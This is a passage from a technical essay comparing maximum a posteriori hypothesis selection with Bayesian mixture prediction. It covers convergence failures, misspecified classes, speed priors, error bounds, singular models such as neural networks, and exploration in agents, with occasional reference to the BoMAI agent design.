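| Chance of a zero, rival | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/128 |
| Rival's probability divided by the truth's, if all symbols so far are ones | 0.667 | 0.778 | 0.726 | 0.750 | 0.738 | 0.744 |

The true source has about a 47% chance of producing only ones. On that sequence, the ratio in the last row converges to about 0.742, alternating above and below that limit. If the ratio of the truth's prior weight to the rival's exactly equals the limit (weights of about 0.426 and 0.574), the MAP hypothesis is the truth after every odd number of ones and the rival after every even number.

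The switching does not harm static MAP prediction, because the two hypotheses become almost the same. After ten 1s, their forecasts for the next symbol differ by about 0.0002. But switching prevents the hybrid method's predictions from converging. This method drops the prior weights and divides one hypothesis's probability for the longer string by the other's for the shorter string, so its "probability" of another 1 alternates between about 0.74 and 1.35. Poland and Hutter conclude that hybrid predictions converge only if the choice of hypothesis stabilises.

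They state two conditions that together guarantee this with probability 1:

- Every hypothesis in the class treats the symbols as independent of one another, although the probabilities may change over time.
- Under the true source, each symbol's probability at each step is either zero or at least some fixed δ > 0.

A source that alternates fair coin flips with the binary digits of π satisfies the second condition. The source in the table violates it because the probability of a 0 shrinks but never reaches zero.

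Hutter's own version of the oscillating example, in his 2009 paper, appears to conflict with this theorem. The true source is a coin with a fixed bias. Under the rival hypothesis, the bias varies from toss to toss and converges to the true value, but rises above and falls below it infinitely often. Hutter writes that the logarithm of the ratio can converge to the exact switching point with probability 1 and oscillate around it. But for a coin that can land either way, the limit of the ratio depends on the tosses, and the probability that it exactly equals the switching point is zero. The coin also meets both of Poland and Hutter's conditions, so the choice should stabilise. This objection does not apply to the example in the table, because its source is so nearly deterministic that one particular sequence has a substantial probability. That example is enough to show that MAP's choice need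 not stabilise, and Hutter's proof of merging does not depend on the coin example.

His second example shows why sorting the hypotheses in advance into groups that no data could separate does not make identification work. Suppose that under both P and Q the first symbol is a fair coin toss. If it is a one, both predict fair tosses from then on. If it is a zero, P predicts a coin that lands on one 30% of the time and Q predicts a coin that does so 70% of the time. Later data can therefore separate P from Q only if the first symbol is a zero. Give the true hypothesis, P, a prior weight of 0.4 and Q a weight of 0.6. After an initial one, the posteriors stay at 0.4 and 0.6 forever, so the MAP hypothesis is always Q, which is false. Its predictions still match P's exactly, because the two differ only about what would have followed an initial zero.

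In this example the MAP forecast and the mixture forecast are identical, although the MAP hypothesis never has a posterior above 0.6. A posterior near 1 on the MAP hypothesis is enough to make the two forecasts agree, but they can also agree because the hypotheses have come to make the same predictions.

MAP does eventually settle on the true hypothesis when every hypothesis treats the data as independent draws from one unchanging distribution. By the law of large numbers, each false hypothesis's ratio then falls to zero at an exponential rate. Hutter reports that the argument extends to stationary ergodic sources, whose statistics stay the same over time and can be estimated from any single long sequence, but essentially no further. He lists the climate, the economy and a driver's life as processes that are not ergodic, because a volcanic eruption or one moment of inattention can change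 them permanently.

### Classes with continuous parameters

Both proofs use the prior weight of the truth, w(P). In a class with a continuous parameter, such as all coins with a bias between 0 and 1, a smooth prior gives each value a probability of zero, so the inequality Bayes[A] ≥ w(P) · P[A] reduces to Bayes[A] ≥ 0, which is always true.

If the prior over a coin's bias is uniform and the true bias is 0.3, the Bayesian mixture cannot merge with the truth. The event "the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 0.3" has probability 1 under the truth but probability 0 under the mixture, even after any number of tosses, so Kalai and Lehrer's converse rules out merging. The MAP hypothesis after n tosses with k heads is a coin with bias k/n, which also gives that event probability 0 unless k/n is exactly 0.3.

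MAP matches the Bayes mixture much better on short-range forecasts. After 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, MAP gives the next toss a 0.3000 chance of heads and the mixture gives it 301/1002, or 0.3004. In such well-behaved classes, MAP predictions converge to Bayesian ones for the next symbol, or any fixed number of symbols, but not for the infinite future. Poland and Hutter note that one can prove the two methods behave alike under further assumptions, such as independent data and a reasonable prior.

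Without such assumptions, even the next-symbol forecast can go wrong. In their 2005 paper on regression, Poland and Hutter write that the mixture predicts excellently over continuous classes under mild conditions, whereas a MAP estimator "can be very bad in general". A standard example is a model that draws each data point from one of two bell curves with equal probability, where the first curve is fixed and wide and the second has an adjustable centre and width. If the second curve is centred on one data point and its width shrinks towards zero, the probability density at that point grows without limit, while the wide curve still accounts for the other points. Unless the prior strongly discourages small widths, the density has no highest value, and the search for a MAP estimate moves towards a model that puts half its probability on a single number, even with more data. The mixture avoids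 this problem because the parameters that produce the spike occupy a tiny region and contribute little to the prediction. Poland and Hutter exclude such cases from their theorem by requiring one upper limit on the densities of all the hypotheses.

Hutter suggests allowing only computable parameter values in the class. Each value can then have a positive weight, and merging holds for a coin with a bias of 0.3. Alternatively, he suggests replacing a whole family, such as all coins, with its Bayes mixture and counting the mixture as one hypothesis. The theorem then covers a source that draws its bias at random from the prior, but not a coin with one particular bias, because that coin is no longer in the class.

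### A class that does not contain the truth

Practitioners rarely believe that one of their hypotheses is exactly true. Hutter mentions an "exaggerated claim" that MDL, unlike Bayesian inference, works even when the truth is outside the hypothesis class. He replies that some hypothesis must be at least close to the truth, and that similar results exist for the Bayesian mixture.

Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, show how badly both methods can do when every hypothesis is slightly wrong. The task is to predict a label, 0 or 1, from an infinite list of binary features. Each feature has one classifier, which outputs that feature's value. To turn the classifiers into hypotheses that assign probabilities, they assume that each classifier errs at some rate θ that doesn't depend on the input, and they give θ a prior.

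They then generate the data so that this assumption fails. In a version with convenient numbers, one good classifier errs on 20% of examples, independently each time. The other classifiers are all bad. They get the easy 40% of examples right, and each guesses at random on the hard 60%. Every bad classifier thus has an error rate of 30%, but all its errors fall on the hard examples.

Consider 1,000 examples, of which about 600 are hard:

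- A given bad classifier guesses all 600 correctly with probability 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. Among the first 2⁶⁰⁰ or so, there is probably one that has made no errors at all.
- Naming that classifier takes a little over 600 bits, if the prior weight of the k-th classifier falls off roughly as 1/k.
- The good classifier is cheap to name, but it has made about 200 errors, and describing which examples they are takes about 720 bits.

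The lucky classifier has the shorter total description, so it is the MAP hypothesis, even though it will err on 30% of new examples. With more data it starts to make errors, but by then another classifier further down the list has made none. The total descriptions of this classifier and the good one have grown in the same proportion, so the good classifier's is still longer, and MAP never returns to it. Grünwald and Langford prove that the probability of this outcome approaches 1, even if the good classifier starts with a prior weight of 0.99.

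The full mixture fails too. For that part of the proof, they make the bad classifiers slightly worse than chance on hard examples, so that a weighted vote among them doesn't help. If the best classifier has error rate μ, their construction can keep both methods at any error rate below H(μ)/2, where H(μ) = −μ log₂ μ − (1−μ) log₂(1−μ). The gap between H(μ)/2 and μ is largest at μ = 0.2, where it is about 16 percentage points. They also prove that the mixture's long-run average error rate cannot exceed H(μ). If the best classifier errs 1% of the time, the construction can keep both methods' error rates near 4%, and the mixture's long-run average cannot exceed about 8%.

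If the class had contained the true distribution, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem would have applied and the good classifier would have won. The failure therefore comes from the false assumption that errors are evenly spread. When the class doesn't contain the true distribution, there is also no general reason to expect MAP and the mixture to agree.

The failure requires a prior that falls off slowly. If the weights fall as 1/k^d, the construction works only for error rates below H(μ)/(2d). The failure also requires a rich class. Bayesian inference remains reliable when the class is finite or has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many patterns of labels a set of classifiers can fit. Grünwald and Langford concede that their way of turning classifiers into probabilities is common for classifiers with real-valued outputs, such as neural networks, but less so for the yes-or-no classifiers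 in their proof. For decision trees, statisticians usually allow a different error rate in each leaf, which avoids the false assumption but requires a much larger class.

Another selection rule avoids the trap with the same prior and the same data. It picks the classifier that minimises

observed error rate + √[(ln(1/w) + ln m) / 2m]

where m is the number of examples and w is the classifier's prior weight. In the example with 1,000 cases, the lucky classifier scores about 0 + 0.46. The good one, with a prior weight of one half, scores about 0.20 + 0.06 and wins. Grünwald and Langford prove that this rule approaches the best error rate in the class for every prior that gives each classifier some weight.

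MAP's failure in this example could also affect a practical version of BoMAI. Its world-models would have to run on limited compute, so the true environment would probably not be among them. Grünwald and Langford's good classifier is the best in its class and can be given any prior weight short of certainty, yet MAP keeps choosing worse classifiers however much data there is. MAP could likewise fail to select the best world-model in a limited class, unless the class is also simple enough for Bayesian inference to stay reliable.

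### A prior that gives the truth no weight

The truth can also be missing in a subtler way, when the infinite sequence has prior probability zero but, for any finite length, some hypothesis matches it that far. This happens under a speed prior. Cohen remarks in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, without proof, that such a prior works with a full mixture but not with MAP.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, provide the evidence for the claim about the mixture. They define a variant of Jürgen Schmidhuber's original speed prior in which each program p that prints the string x contributes according to its length and its running time:

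S(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p) / (time p takes to print x)

Printing n symbols takes at least n steps, so S gives any string of n symbols a probability of at most 1/n. Every infinite sequence, even an endless run of ones, therefore has probability zero. Blackwell and Dubins's condition thus fails, and the mixture can never merge with a deterministic truth.

S can still predict the next symbol well, because the probability it gives the true sequence falls slowly. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n symbols of the true sequence in n² steps. Then S gives those symbols a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰/n². The bound that Filan and colleagues use implies that a predictor that always picks the more likely symbol under S makes at most about 194 errors in the first million symbols and 222 in the first billion. For random sources whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time, the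 expected extra loss over n symbols, relative to a predictor that knows the true probabilities, grows no faster than √(n log n), so the extra loss per symbol goes to zero.

For Schmidhuber's original prior, Filan and colleagues prove the logarithmic bound only for deterministic sequences. The random case is open, and they suspect the result fails there. Cohen's statement about the mixture is thus correct for the variant, and for the original when the sequence is deterministic.

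Under a speed prior, Poland and Hutter's bound no longer guarantees that MAP predictions converge. Their bound on MAP's cumulative error depends on 1/w, where w is the weight of the truth, while the mixture's bound depends on the logarithm of 1/w. Under a speed prior, the true program's share of the probability shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of steps. Its logarithm changes slowly, so the mixture's bound remains useful, but the MAP bound would grow at least in proportion to n, which would allow an error at every step.

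MAP can do this badly when the truth has no prior weight, as a small example shows. Suppose hypothesis i predicts i − 1 ones followed by zeros forever, and has a prior weight of 1/(i(i+1)), so that the weights sum to 1. The true sequence is ones forever, which is not in the class. After n ones, the highest-weight hypothesis that still fits the data predicts a zero next, so MAP is wrong every time. The mixture gives another one a probability of (n+1)/(n+2), as in the raven example. After 98 ones, that probability is 99%, while MAP's is 0, and the gap between the two forecasts grows as the data accumulate.

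The hypotheses in this example are not weighted by running time, so it illustrates Cohen's remark without proving it for the speed prior. It does show how much MAP's errors depend on whether the prior includes the true hypothesis. Adding "ones forever" with a weight of 0.001, and scaling the other weights down to make room, limits MAP to 31 errors. After those errors, the true hypothesis has the highest weight among the hypotheses that still fit the data.

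## How many more mistakes MAP makes before it converges

Hutter proved that MAP predictions eventually converge to the truth, but his theorem doesn't limit how many errors they make first. For forecasts of the next symbol, Poland and Hutter proved limits on the total error of MAP and of the Bayes mixture, and MAP's limit is exponentially larger. For some classes of hypotheses, MAP's total error comes close to that limit. For many others, including some of the most common models in statistics, the two methods make nearly the same errors.

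### The gap at a single moment

The MAP forecast lies within 1 − p of the mixture's in total variation distance, where p is the posterior of the MAP hypothesis. How fast p rises depends on how much evidence each observation supplies. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, and the true one has a prior 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times its rival's, a deficit of 100 bits. If each observation favours the true hypothesis by 0.01 bits on average, the two posteriors become equal after about 10,000 observations. A coin toss supplies about this much evidence when the coin is fair and the rival hypothesis is that it lands heads 55.9% of the time. The number of tosses needed can vary widely, because the evidence from 10,000 tosses has a standard deviation of about 17 bits, which is as much as 1,700 tosses supply on average.

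For most of that time, MAP and the mixture agree. After 9,000 tosses the true hypothesis is typically still ten bits behind its rival, so the rival has a posterior of 0.999 and both methods give heads a probability of about 0.559. The larger posterior is below 0.99 for only about 1,300 tosses around the crossing point, and even then the forecasts for the next toss differ by at most 0.03. MAP approximates the mixture very well here, although both are wrong for some 10,000 tosses. MAP does much worse than the mixture only if p stays low for a long time, which requires many rivals.

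### Eliminating hypotheses one at a time or by the half

Hutter also compares how many errors the two methods make when every hypothesis predicts one definite sequence. Each error by MAP then eliminates the hypothesis that made it. If the true hypothesis has the m-th largest prior weight, MAP makes at most m − 1 errors.

A reasoner with the full mixture predicts the symbol backed by most of the remaining weight. If that symbol is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight is eliminated. After k errors, at most 2⁻ᵏ of the original weight is left, which includes the weight w of the true hypothesis, so w ≤ 2⁻ᵏ and k ≤ log₂(1/w).

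With weights proportional to 1/i², the true hypothesis at place m has a weight of about 0.61/m², and the mixture makes at most 2 log₂ m + 0.7 errors. If the true hypothesis is at place 1,000, MAP can make up to 999 errors and the mixture at most 20. At place 1,000,000, the limits are 999,999 and 40.

Forecasting h symbols at a time multiplies both bounds by h. A hypothesis may be wrong only about the last of the h symbols, so the reasoner makes h bad forecasts before it can check the first of them.

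MAP reaches its error limit only if the hypotheses ranked above the truth are contradicted one at a time. Suppose instead that 999 hypotheses rank above the truth and each predicts its own random string of binary digits. Each new symbol contradicts about half of those that remain. All 999 are eliminated after about 11 symbols, and MAP makes between five and six errors on average.

Hutter's example of a hard case for the mixture has 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, one for every string of ten binary digits, each followed by zeros forever. Before each of the first ten symbols, half of the surviving hypotheses predict 0 and half predict 1, so the mixture can err up to ten times. MAP cannot err more than ten times either, because all the hypotheses predict 0 from the eleventh symbol on.

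### Bounds on the total error

When hypotheses give probabilities, it no longer makes sense to count errors. Poland and Hutter measure the error of a forecast by the squared difference between its probability for a symbol and the true one, added up over all possible symbols. They then add up the expected error over all time steps. If the class contains the truth with prior weight w, the totals satisfy

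Bayes mixture: total squared error ≤ ln(1/w)

dynamic MAP, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one: total squared error ≤ 1/w + ln(1/w)

The bound for the mixture goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who proved it in 1978 for the class of all computable hypotheses.

| Prior weight of the truth | Limit for the mixture | Limit for dynamic MAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2.3 | 12.3 |
| 1/1,000 | 6.9 | 1,007 |
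| 1/1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1,000,014 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 69.3 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

A limit on the total squared error also limits how often large errors occur. The expected number of steps at which a forecast is off by more than ε is at most the expected total squared error divided by ε². With a prior weight of one in a million, the mixture's forecast is off by more than 0.1 on at most about 1,400 steps on average. For dynamic MAP, the same calculation gives a limit of 100 million steps.

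The proof for the mixture takes three steps:

1. At each time step, the squared error is at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the forecast from the truth. This divergence is the expected value of ln(P(a | x) / Bayes(a | x)), where P is the true distribution and a is the next symbol. It measures how much log loss the forecast incurs beyond what the truth would incur, where log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.
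2. Adding these logarithms over n steps is the same as multiplying the ratios, and the product is simply P(x) / Bayes(x) for the whole string x of n symbols.
3. As in the merging proof, Bayes(x) is at least w · P(x), so the ratio is at most 1/w and its logarithm at most ln(1/w).

Much of this carries over to dynamic MAP. Its score Best(x), the highest value of w(Q) · Q(x), is also at least w · P(x), because the truth is one of the candidates. But the ratios Best(xa) / Best(x) can add up to more than one, and rescaling them lowers the probability of the symbol that occurs. In the example with posteriors of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the ratios were 1 and 0.75, so rescaling costs ln 1.75, or 0.56 nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.)

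Poland and Hutter bound the total cost of rescaling as follows:

1. Since ln u is at most u − 1, the cost after a string x is at most (Σ Best(xa) − Best(x)) / Best(x), with the sum running over the next symbol a.
2. To get the expected cost, multiply by P(x) and add over all strings x of the same length. The factor P(x) / Best(x) is at most 1/w, so the expected cost is at most 1/w times the growth in the sum of all Best scores from one length to the next.
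3. Over n steps, this growth adds up to less than the sum of Best(x) over all strings of length n. Best(x) never exceeds Bayes(x), and the values of Bayes(x) add up to at most one. The total cost is thus at most 1/w.

The exponential difference comes from the second step. The mixture is already a probability distribution and needs no rescaling, so 1/w appears in the proof for the mixture only inside a logarithm.

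Static MAP, the kind BoMAI uses, has an error limit of the same order. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, show that static MAP's forecasts differ from the unscaled dynamic forecasts by a total of at most 3/w. They combine this with the dynamic result to show that static MAP's total squared error is at most 21/w.

They use squared error because the log loss of static MAP can be infinite. In their example, the two hypotheses are a fair coin, which is the true one, and a coin that always lands on 0, with equal prior weights. If the first toss is a 0, which happens half the time, the second coin becomes the MAP hypothesis. Static MAP then gives a 1 probability 0 on the next toss, so its expected log loss is infinite. After the same first toss, the mixture gives a 1 probability 1/6, and dynamic MAP gives it 1/5 after rescaling. The mixture's total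 extra log loss over all tosses is at most ln 2.

The two-coin race with the 100-bit handicap shows how loose MAP's limit can be. For about 10,000 tosses, both methods' probabilities for heads and tails are each off by 0.059, a combined squared error of 0.0069 per toss. The total is about 69 for the mixture, just under its limit of 69.3, and about 70 for MAP, whose limit is 10³⁰.

The same example shows a slip in Hutter's 2009 paper, which lists bounds of this form for the sum of the absolute differences instead of their squares. In the race, the absolute differences for heads and tails total 0.117 per toss, so the mixture's sum exceeds 1,100, but Hutter's formula would allow at most 69.3.

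### A thousand hypotheses that fail in turn

MAP's limit is nevertheless the right one for some classes. Poland and Hutter prove this with the hypotheses of the raven example, now weighted equally. There are 1,024 hypotheses, so each has a prior weight of 1/1,024. Hypothesis i, for i from 1 to 1,023, predicts i − 1 ones followed by zeros forever. The last hypothesis, which is true, predicts ones forever.

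For the first symbol, hypothesis 1 predicts a zero and all the others predict a one. The symbol is a one, which eliminates only hypothesis 1. Hypothesis 2 then predicts a zero, and so on. Each symbol up to the 1,023rd eliminates exactly one hypothesis.

All the surviving hypotheses have the same posterior, so static MAP has to break a tie. If the tie always goes to the hypothesis that is about to fail, static MAP makes 1,023 wrong predictions in a row, each made with probability 1, and its total squared error is 2,046. It makes the same 1,023 errors without ties if the prior weights fall very slightly from each hypothesis to the next, with the truth last. If the truth has even slightly more weight than each of the others, MAP makes no errors.

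Dynamic MAP gives "another one" and "a zero" equal best scores, so it forecasts one half for each symbol at all 1,023 steps. Its total squared error is 511.5.

The mixture also takes account of how many hypotheses predict each symbol. With k of them left, it gives a zero a probability of 1/k. Its probability for the observed run of ones is the product

1023/1024 · 1022/1023 · … · 1/2 = 1/1024

so its total log loss is ln 1024, or about 6.9 nats. The squared error at a step is 2/k², and adding this up for k from 1,024 down to 2 gives about 1.3.

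| Method | Squared error per step | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Static MAP, unlucky ties | 2 | 2,046 |
| Dynamic MAP | 0.5 | 511.5 |
| Bayes mixture | from 0.000002 up to 0.5 | 1.3 |

The mixture's forecasts get worse as the data accumulate. The probability it assigns to a zero rises from 0.1% at the start to about 4% after 1,000 ones, and to 50% just before the data rule out the last rival hypothesis. This is consistent with the bounds, which limit the total error but not when it occurs.

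Ignoring constants, the bound 1/w equals 2 raised to the number of bits in the description of the truth. Ten bits single out one hypothesis among 1,024, and MAP may make about a thousand errors before finding it. With twenty bits, it may make about a million.

### Coins

In that example, each hypothesis predicts perfectly until it suddenly fails. Poland and Hutter (2006), in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, show that the total error of static MAP can be of order 1/w even for a class of coins, where every toss bears on every hypothesis.

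The true coin in their construction is fair. The false coins land heads with probability 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, halving the distance to 1/2 each time, and all the coins have equal prior weights. With 2ᴺ coins, the total squared error of MAP's estimate of the chance of heads is at least (2ᴺ − 5)/84. This lower bound is about 12 for 1,024 coins and about 12,500 for 2²⁰ coins (about a million). The mixture's upper bounds on the same error are 3.5 and 6.9.

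Each false coin adds about the same amount to MAP's total squared error. Halving a false coin's distance from the fair coin cuts the squared error to a quarter, but telling the two coins apart then takes about four times as many tosses.

The mixture avoids these errors because nearly all of the coins are nearly fair. With 1,024 coins, its forecast before the first toss is 0.5005. Suppose that 55 of the first 100 tosses are heads. MAP chooses the coin that fits best, which has a 0.5625 chance of heads. But this coin makes the data only about 1.6 times as probable as the fair coin does, and around a thousand coins are very close to fair. The mixture's forecast is therefore still close to one half, at about 0.5002.

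Giving the true coin twice the weight of each of the others does not keep MAP's total error low here, although it would in the deterministic example. Poland and Hutter conclude that the total depends more on how the false hypotheses are arranged than on the weight of the true one.

But the total of 12,500 is misleading as a measure of harm. Most of it comes from errors that are extremely small and extremely late. The thirtieth false coin differs from a fair one by less than a billionth, and it takes something like 10¹⁸ tosses to rule it out. At any one time, MAP's error is small. For n of at least 3, Poland and Hutter bound the expected squared error after n tosses by

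(ln 2) · K / 2n + √(2 · (ln 2) · K · ln n) / n + 6 · ln n / n

where K = log₂(1/w) is the description length of the true coin. With K = 20 and n = 10,000, this is 0.0078, so the typical error is below nine percentage points. The bound contains the logarithm of 1/w and not 1/w itself.

Poland and Hutter (2005) call this behaviour "tolerable in practice", unlike that in the example with 1,024 failing hypotheses, where the error stays large for about 1/w steps. They cite later work proving that the error falls rapidly for every class whose hypotheses treat the data as independent draws from one distribution, provided the prior weights fall off fast enough. The deterministic example shows that no such result can hold for all classes.

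Poland and Hutter's 2006 paper also gives conditions under which MAP's total squared error is small. Roughly, false coins with short descriptions must not have biases too close to the true one. More precisely, suppose there are constants a and b such that, close to the truth, any false coin with a j-bit description has a bias at least 2 to the power −(aj + b) away from the true bias. Then MAP's total squared error is at most a constant times K. The class with halving distances violates this condition badly, since with 1,024 coins it has ten-bit descriptions for biases within 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the truth.

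Several natural classes satisfy it:

- The possible biases are the finite binary fractions, such as 0.1011 (which is 11/16), and each has a description at least as long as its number of digits.
- The biases are a smooth function of such fractions, for example a polynomial. This covers the task of identifying a physical parameter that determines the chance of heads.

A finite class has a separate bound, a constant times the number of coins plus K, which is useful when someone tests a few hypotheses against each other.

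Poland and Hutter call the constant from the proof "quite huge" and guess that the true one is perhaps 16. Their simulations gave much better results for binary fractions, with a total of at most K/2. Their code describes 11/16 in eight bits, so the total is at most 4, compared with the mixture's limit of 2.8.

They could not settle the case that matters most for theories of universal prediction, where the class contains every computable bias and each bias's description length is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Their main theorem gives no meaningful bound for this case. They also show that the choice of programming language can bring back slow convergence. If N-bit programs in the chosen language print the biases of the slow example, MAP's total error is at least of order 2ᴺ, and for moderate N such a language is almost as natural as any other.

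All of these favourable results concern independent tosses of one coin. BoMAI's world-models let the future depend on the past in any computable way, so only the general bounds apply to its predictions. Its definition also does not rule out a series of world-models that fail one after another.

### Estimating a mean

For a class with a continuous parameter, neither method's total error is bounded. A standard example is a series of measurements with Gaussian noise of known variance σ², an unknown mean, and a flat prior on that mean.

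After n measurements with average m, the posterior for the mean is a Gaussian with centre m and variance σ²/n. The MAP estimate is m, and the MAP forecast for the next measurement is a Gaussian with centre m and variance σ². The mixture's forecast has the same centre but a slightly larger variance, σ²(1 + 1/n), because it includes the uncertainty about the mean.

The expected extra log loss of each forecast follows from the formula for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two Gaussians. For MAP it is the expected squared error of m divided by 2σ². The squared error is σ²/n on average, so the loss is

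MAP: 1/(2n)

For the mixture, the divergence is

½ · [ln(1 + 1/n) + (σ² + (m − true mean)²) / (σ²(1 + 1/n)) − 1]

The average of the fraction is exactly one, so the last two terms cancel and leave

mixture: ½ · ln(1 + 1/n)

After one measurement, MAP's loss is 0.50 nats and the mixture's is 0.35. After ten, the losses are 0.050 and 0.048. The difference after n measurements shrinks like 1/(4n²), so its sum over all n ≥ 1 is finite and equals half of Euler's constant, or about 0.29 nats. Each method's total loss keeps growing, roughly as ½ ln n. After a thousand measurements, MAP has lost a total of 3.74 nats and the mixture 3.45.

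Estimating d independent means at once makes all of these numbers d times as large. MAP therefore loses at most 0.29 nats per parameter relative to the mixture, mostly in the first few measurements.

### Neural networks and other singular models

The Gaussian mean is an example of a regular model. In a regular model, different parameter values always give different predictions, and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes in the parameters affect the predictions, is positive-definite. For regular models with d parameters, both methods have an expected loss of about d/(2n) after n observations if the truth is in the class.

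Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) explain in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* why neural networks do not fit this description. In a network with the common ReLU activation, which keeps positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights does not change the network's output. Many parameter values therefore give identical predictions, which makes the model singular.

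Sumio Watanabe developed the theory of such models. According to the formulas that Murfet and colleagues take from him, the expected losses for large n are

mixture: λ/n

MAP: C/n

The number λ is the learning coefficient, also known as the real log canonical threshold. It is defined by the prior probability of the parameter values whose predictions are within a Kullback–Leibler divergence t of the truth, which shrinks roughly as t to the power λ as t goes to zero. In a regular model λ is d/2, and in a singular model it can be much smaller, because many directions in parameter space leave the predictions unchanged or almost unchanged. C is the maximum of a certain random function and is generally larger than λ. In regular models C also equals d/2, so the difference disappears.

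A small example shows where the maximum comes from. Suppose each observation is ten numbers, each with independent noise of variance one. Under the model, at most one of the ten has a nonzero mean, and the parameters are the position of that number and its mean. In truth all ten means are zero, so the true distribution is the same whichever position is chosen.

After n observations, the MAP estimate (with a smooth prior) picks the number whose average is furthest from zero and treats that average as a real mean. The largest of ten squared standard Gaussian variables is about 3.8 on average, so MAP's expected loss is half of 3.8/n, or 1.9/n. The mixture spreads its weight over all ten possibilities, and its loss is only 0.5/n. MAP's loss is almost four times as large because it uses only the possibility that best fits the noise.

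In this example, the gap between the totals grows without limit, but only because the true means are exactly zero. It is about 1.4 · ln n, or ten nats after a thousand observations and 19 after a million, whereas for a single Gaussian mean it never exceeds 0.29. If one of the true means in the example were 0.1, it would be detectable after a few thousand observations, and both methods would then lose about 0.5/n.

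The learning coefficient of a network can be far below half the number of its parameters. Murfet and colleagues estimated it for a small ReLU network with 21 parameters and got values between 0.53 and 0.56, whereas a regular model with that many parameters would have λ = 10.5. The estimates rose slightly as they made the true function more complicated. The theory does not strictly cover ReLU networks, but a close variant that it does cover gave almost the same values.

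To compare MAP with the mixture directly, they trained small networks on data from a randomly initialised network of the same design. Sampling the whole posterior is hard, so they kept the early layers at their MAP values and sampled only the last layer or the last two. They then measured how fast the loss fell with 1/n. The slope estimates the coefficient in the formulas above, so a lower number is better:

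| Early layers | Final activation | MAP | Last layer sampled | Last two layers sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer | none | 10.7 | 6.4 | 9.7 |
| 5 hidden layers | none | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| 1 hidden layer | ReLU | 5.3 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 5 hidden layers | ReLU | 1.98 | 1.47 | 0.84 |

MAP did worst in every row, by a factor of 1.1 to 2.4. These ratios do not measure the full gap, because most of each network stayed at its MAP values. The experiment also tested an approximation to the mixture that needs less computation and replaces the posterior with a Gaussian around its peak. When applied to the last layer, this approximation had a slope above 1,000 in all four designs, so a poor approximation to the mixture can be far worse than MAP.

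*An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) cites Watanabe's results that Bayesian inference has a smaller loss on new data than maximum likelihood or MAP in singular models. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for the mixture's total log loss over n observations. This total exceeds the true distribution's loss by λ ln n − (θ − 1) ln ln n, plus a term bounded in probability, where θ is a whole number that also depends on the geometry of the best parameters.

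These formulas are hard to evaluate numerically. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (Kurumadani, 2024) notes that exact values of λ are known for particular singular models, such as reduced-rank regression, but that there is no broadly applicable method of calculating them. The formulas also describe only the limit as n goes to infinity. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) calls the theory "inherently asymptotic" and develops a version for finite data. It adds that the original arguments do not apply directly to models with far more parameters than observations, such as many large neural networks.

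## Acting on one hypothesis: hedging, exploration and untested beliefs

A forecaster sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so its errors show up in the data, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. A wrong world-model can therefore reduce an agent's reward and also keep it from seeing the evidence that would correct the model. Two agents with the same hypotheses and posterior can behave very differently if one plans with the MAP hypothesis and the other with the mixture. The difference is usually largest early in their lifetimes, when no hypothesis has a high posterior probability.

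### Hedging

Suppose an agent can go left or right, and has three hypotheses with posteriors of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Under the first, left gives a reward of 1 and right gives 0.9. Under the other two, left gives nothing and right gives 0.8.

A MAP agent plans as if the first hypothesis were true and goes left, for an expected reward of 0.4. A Bayes-optimal agent goes right, for an expected reward of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.84. Compared with going left, going right loses 0.1 if the first hypothesis is true and gains 0.8 if it is false, but the MAP agent ignores the second case.

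A high posterior limits this kind of loss. Let p be the posterior of the MAP hypothesis, and suppose the total reward lies between 0 and m. If the MAP hypothesis is true, the MAP agent's plan is at least as good as any other. If it is false, the plan falls short of the Bayes-optimal one by at most m. Therefore

expected loss from planning with MAP ≤ (1 − p) · m

In the example, the limit is 0.6 and the actual loss is 0.44. With p = 0.99, the limit would be 0.01 for a single choice, but 1 for a plan of 100 steps that are each worth up to 1 unit of reward.

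Facing the same choice ten times need not increase the loss. If the MAP agent goes left and gets nothing, it rejects the first hypothesis and goes right from then on. Its expected total is 8.32. The Bayes-optimal agent goes right first and learns from the payment which case it is in. Its expected total is 8.76, so the gap is still 0.44.

The gap is much larger when the agent cannot undo its first mistake. Suppose that, under the second and third hypotheses, going left also drops the agent into a pit where it never earns anything again. The MAP agent's expected total over ten rounds is then 4, while the Bayes-optimal agent's is still 8.76.

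### The value of information

Now suppose the agent chooses between two levers, known as arms, at each of ten steps. One arm pays 0.5 every time, and the agent knows this. There is a 0.4 probability that the other arm pays 1 every time and a 0.6 probability that it never pays anything.

The MAP hypothesis, with probability 0.6, is that the unknown arm gives no reward. A MAP agent therefore pulls the known arm ten times and gets 5. A Bayes-optimal agent tries the unknown arm once. If that pull gives a reward, the agent keeps pulling that arm and gets 10 in total. If it doesn't, the agent goes back to the known arm and gets 4.5. The expected total is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 6.7. An agent that knew from the start which hypothesis was true would expect 7, so having to test the unknown arm lowers the expected total by only 0.3.

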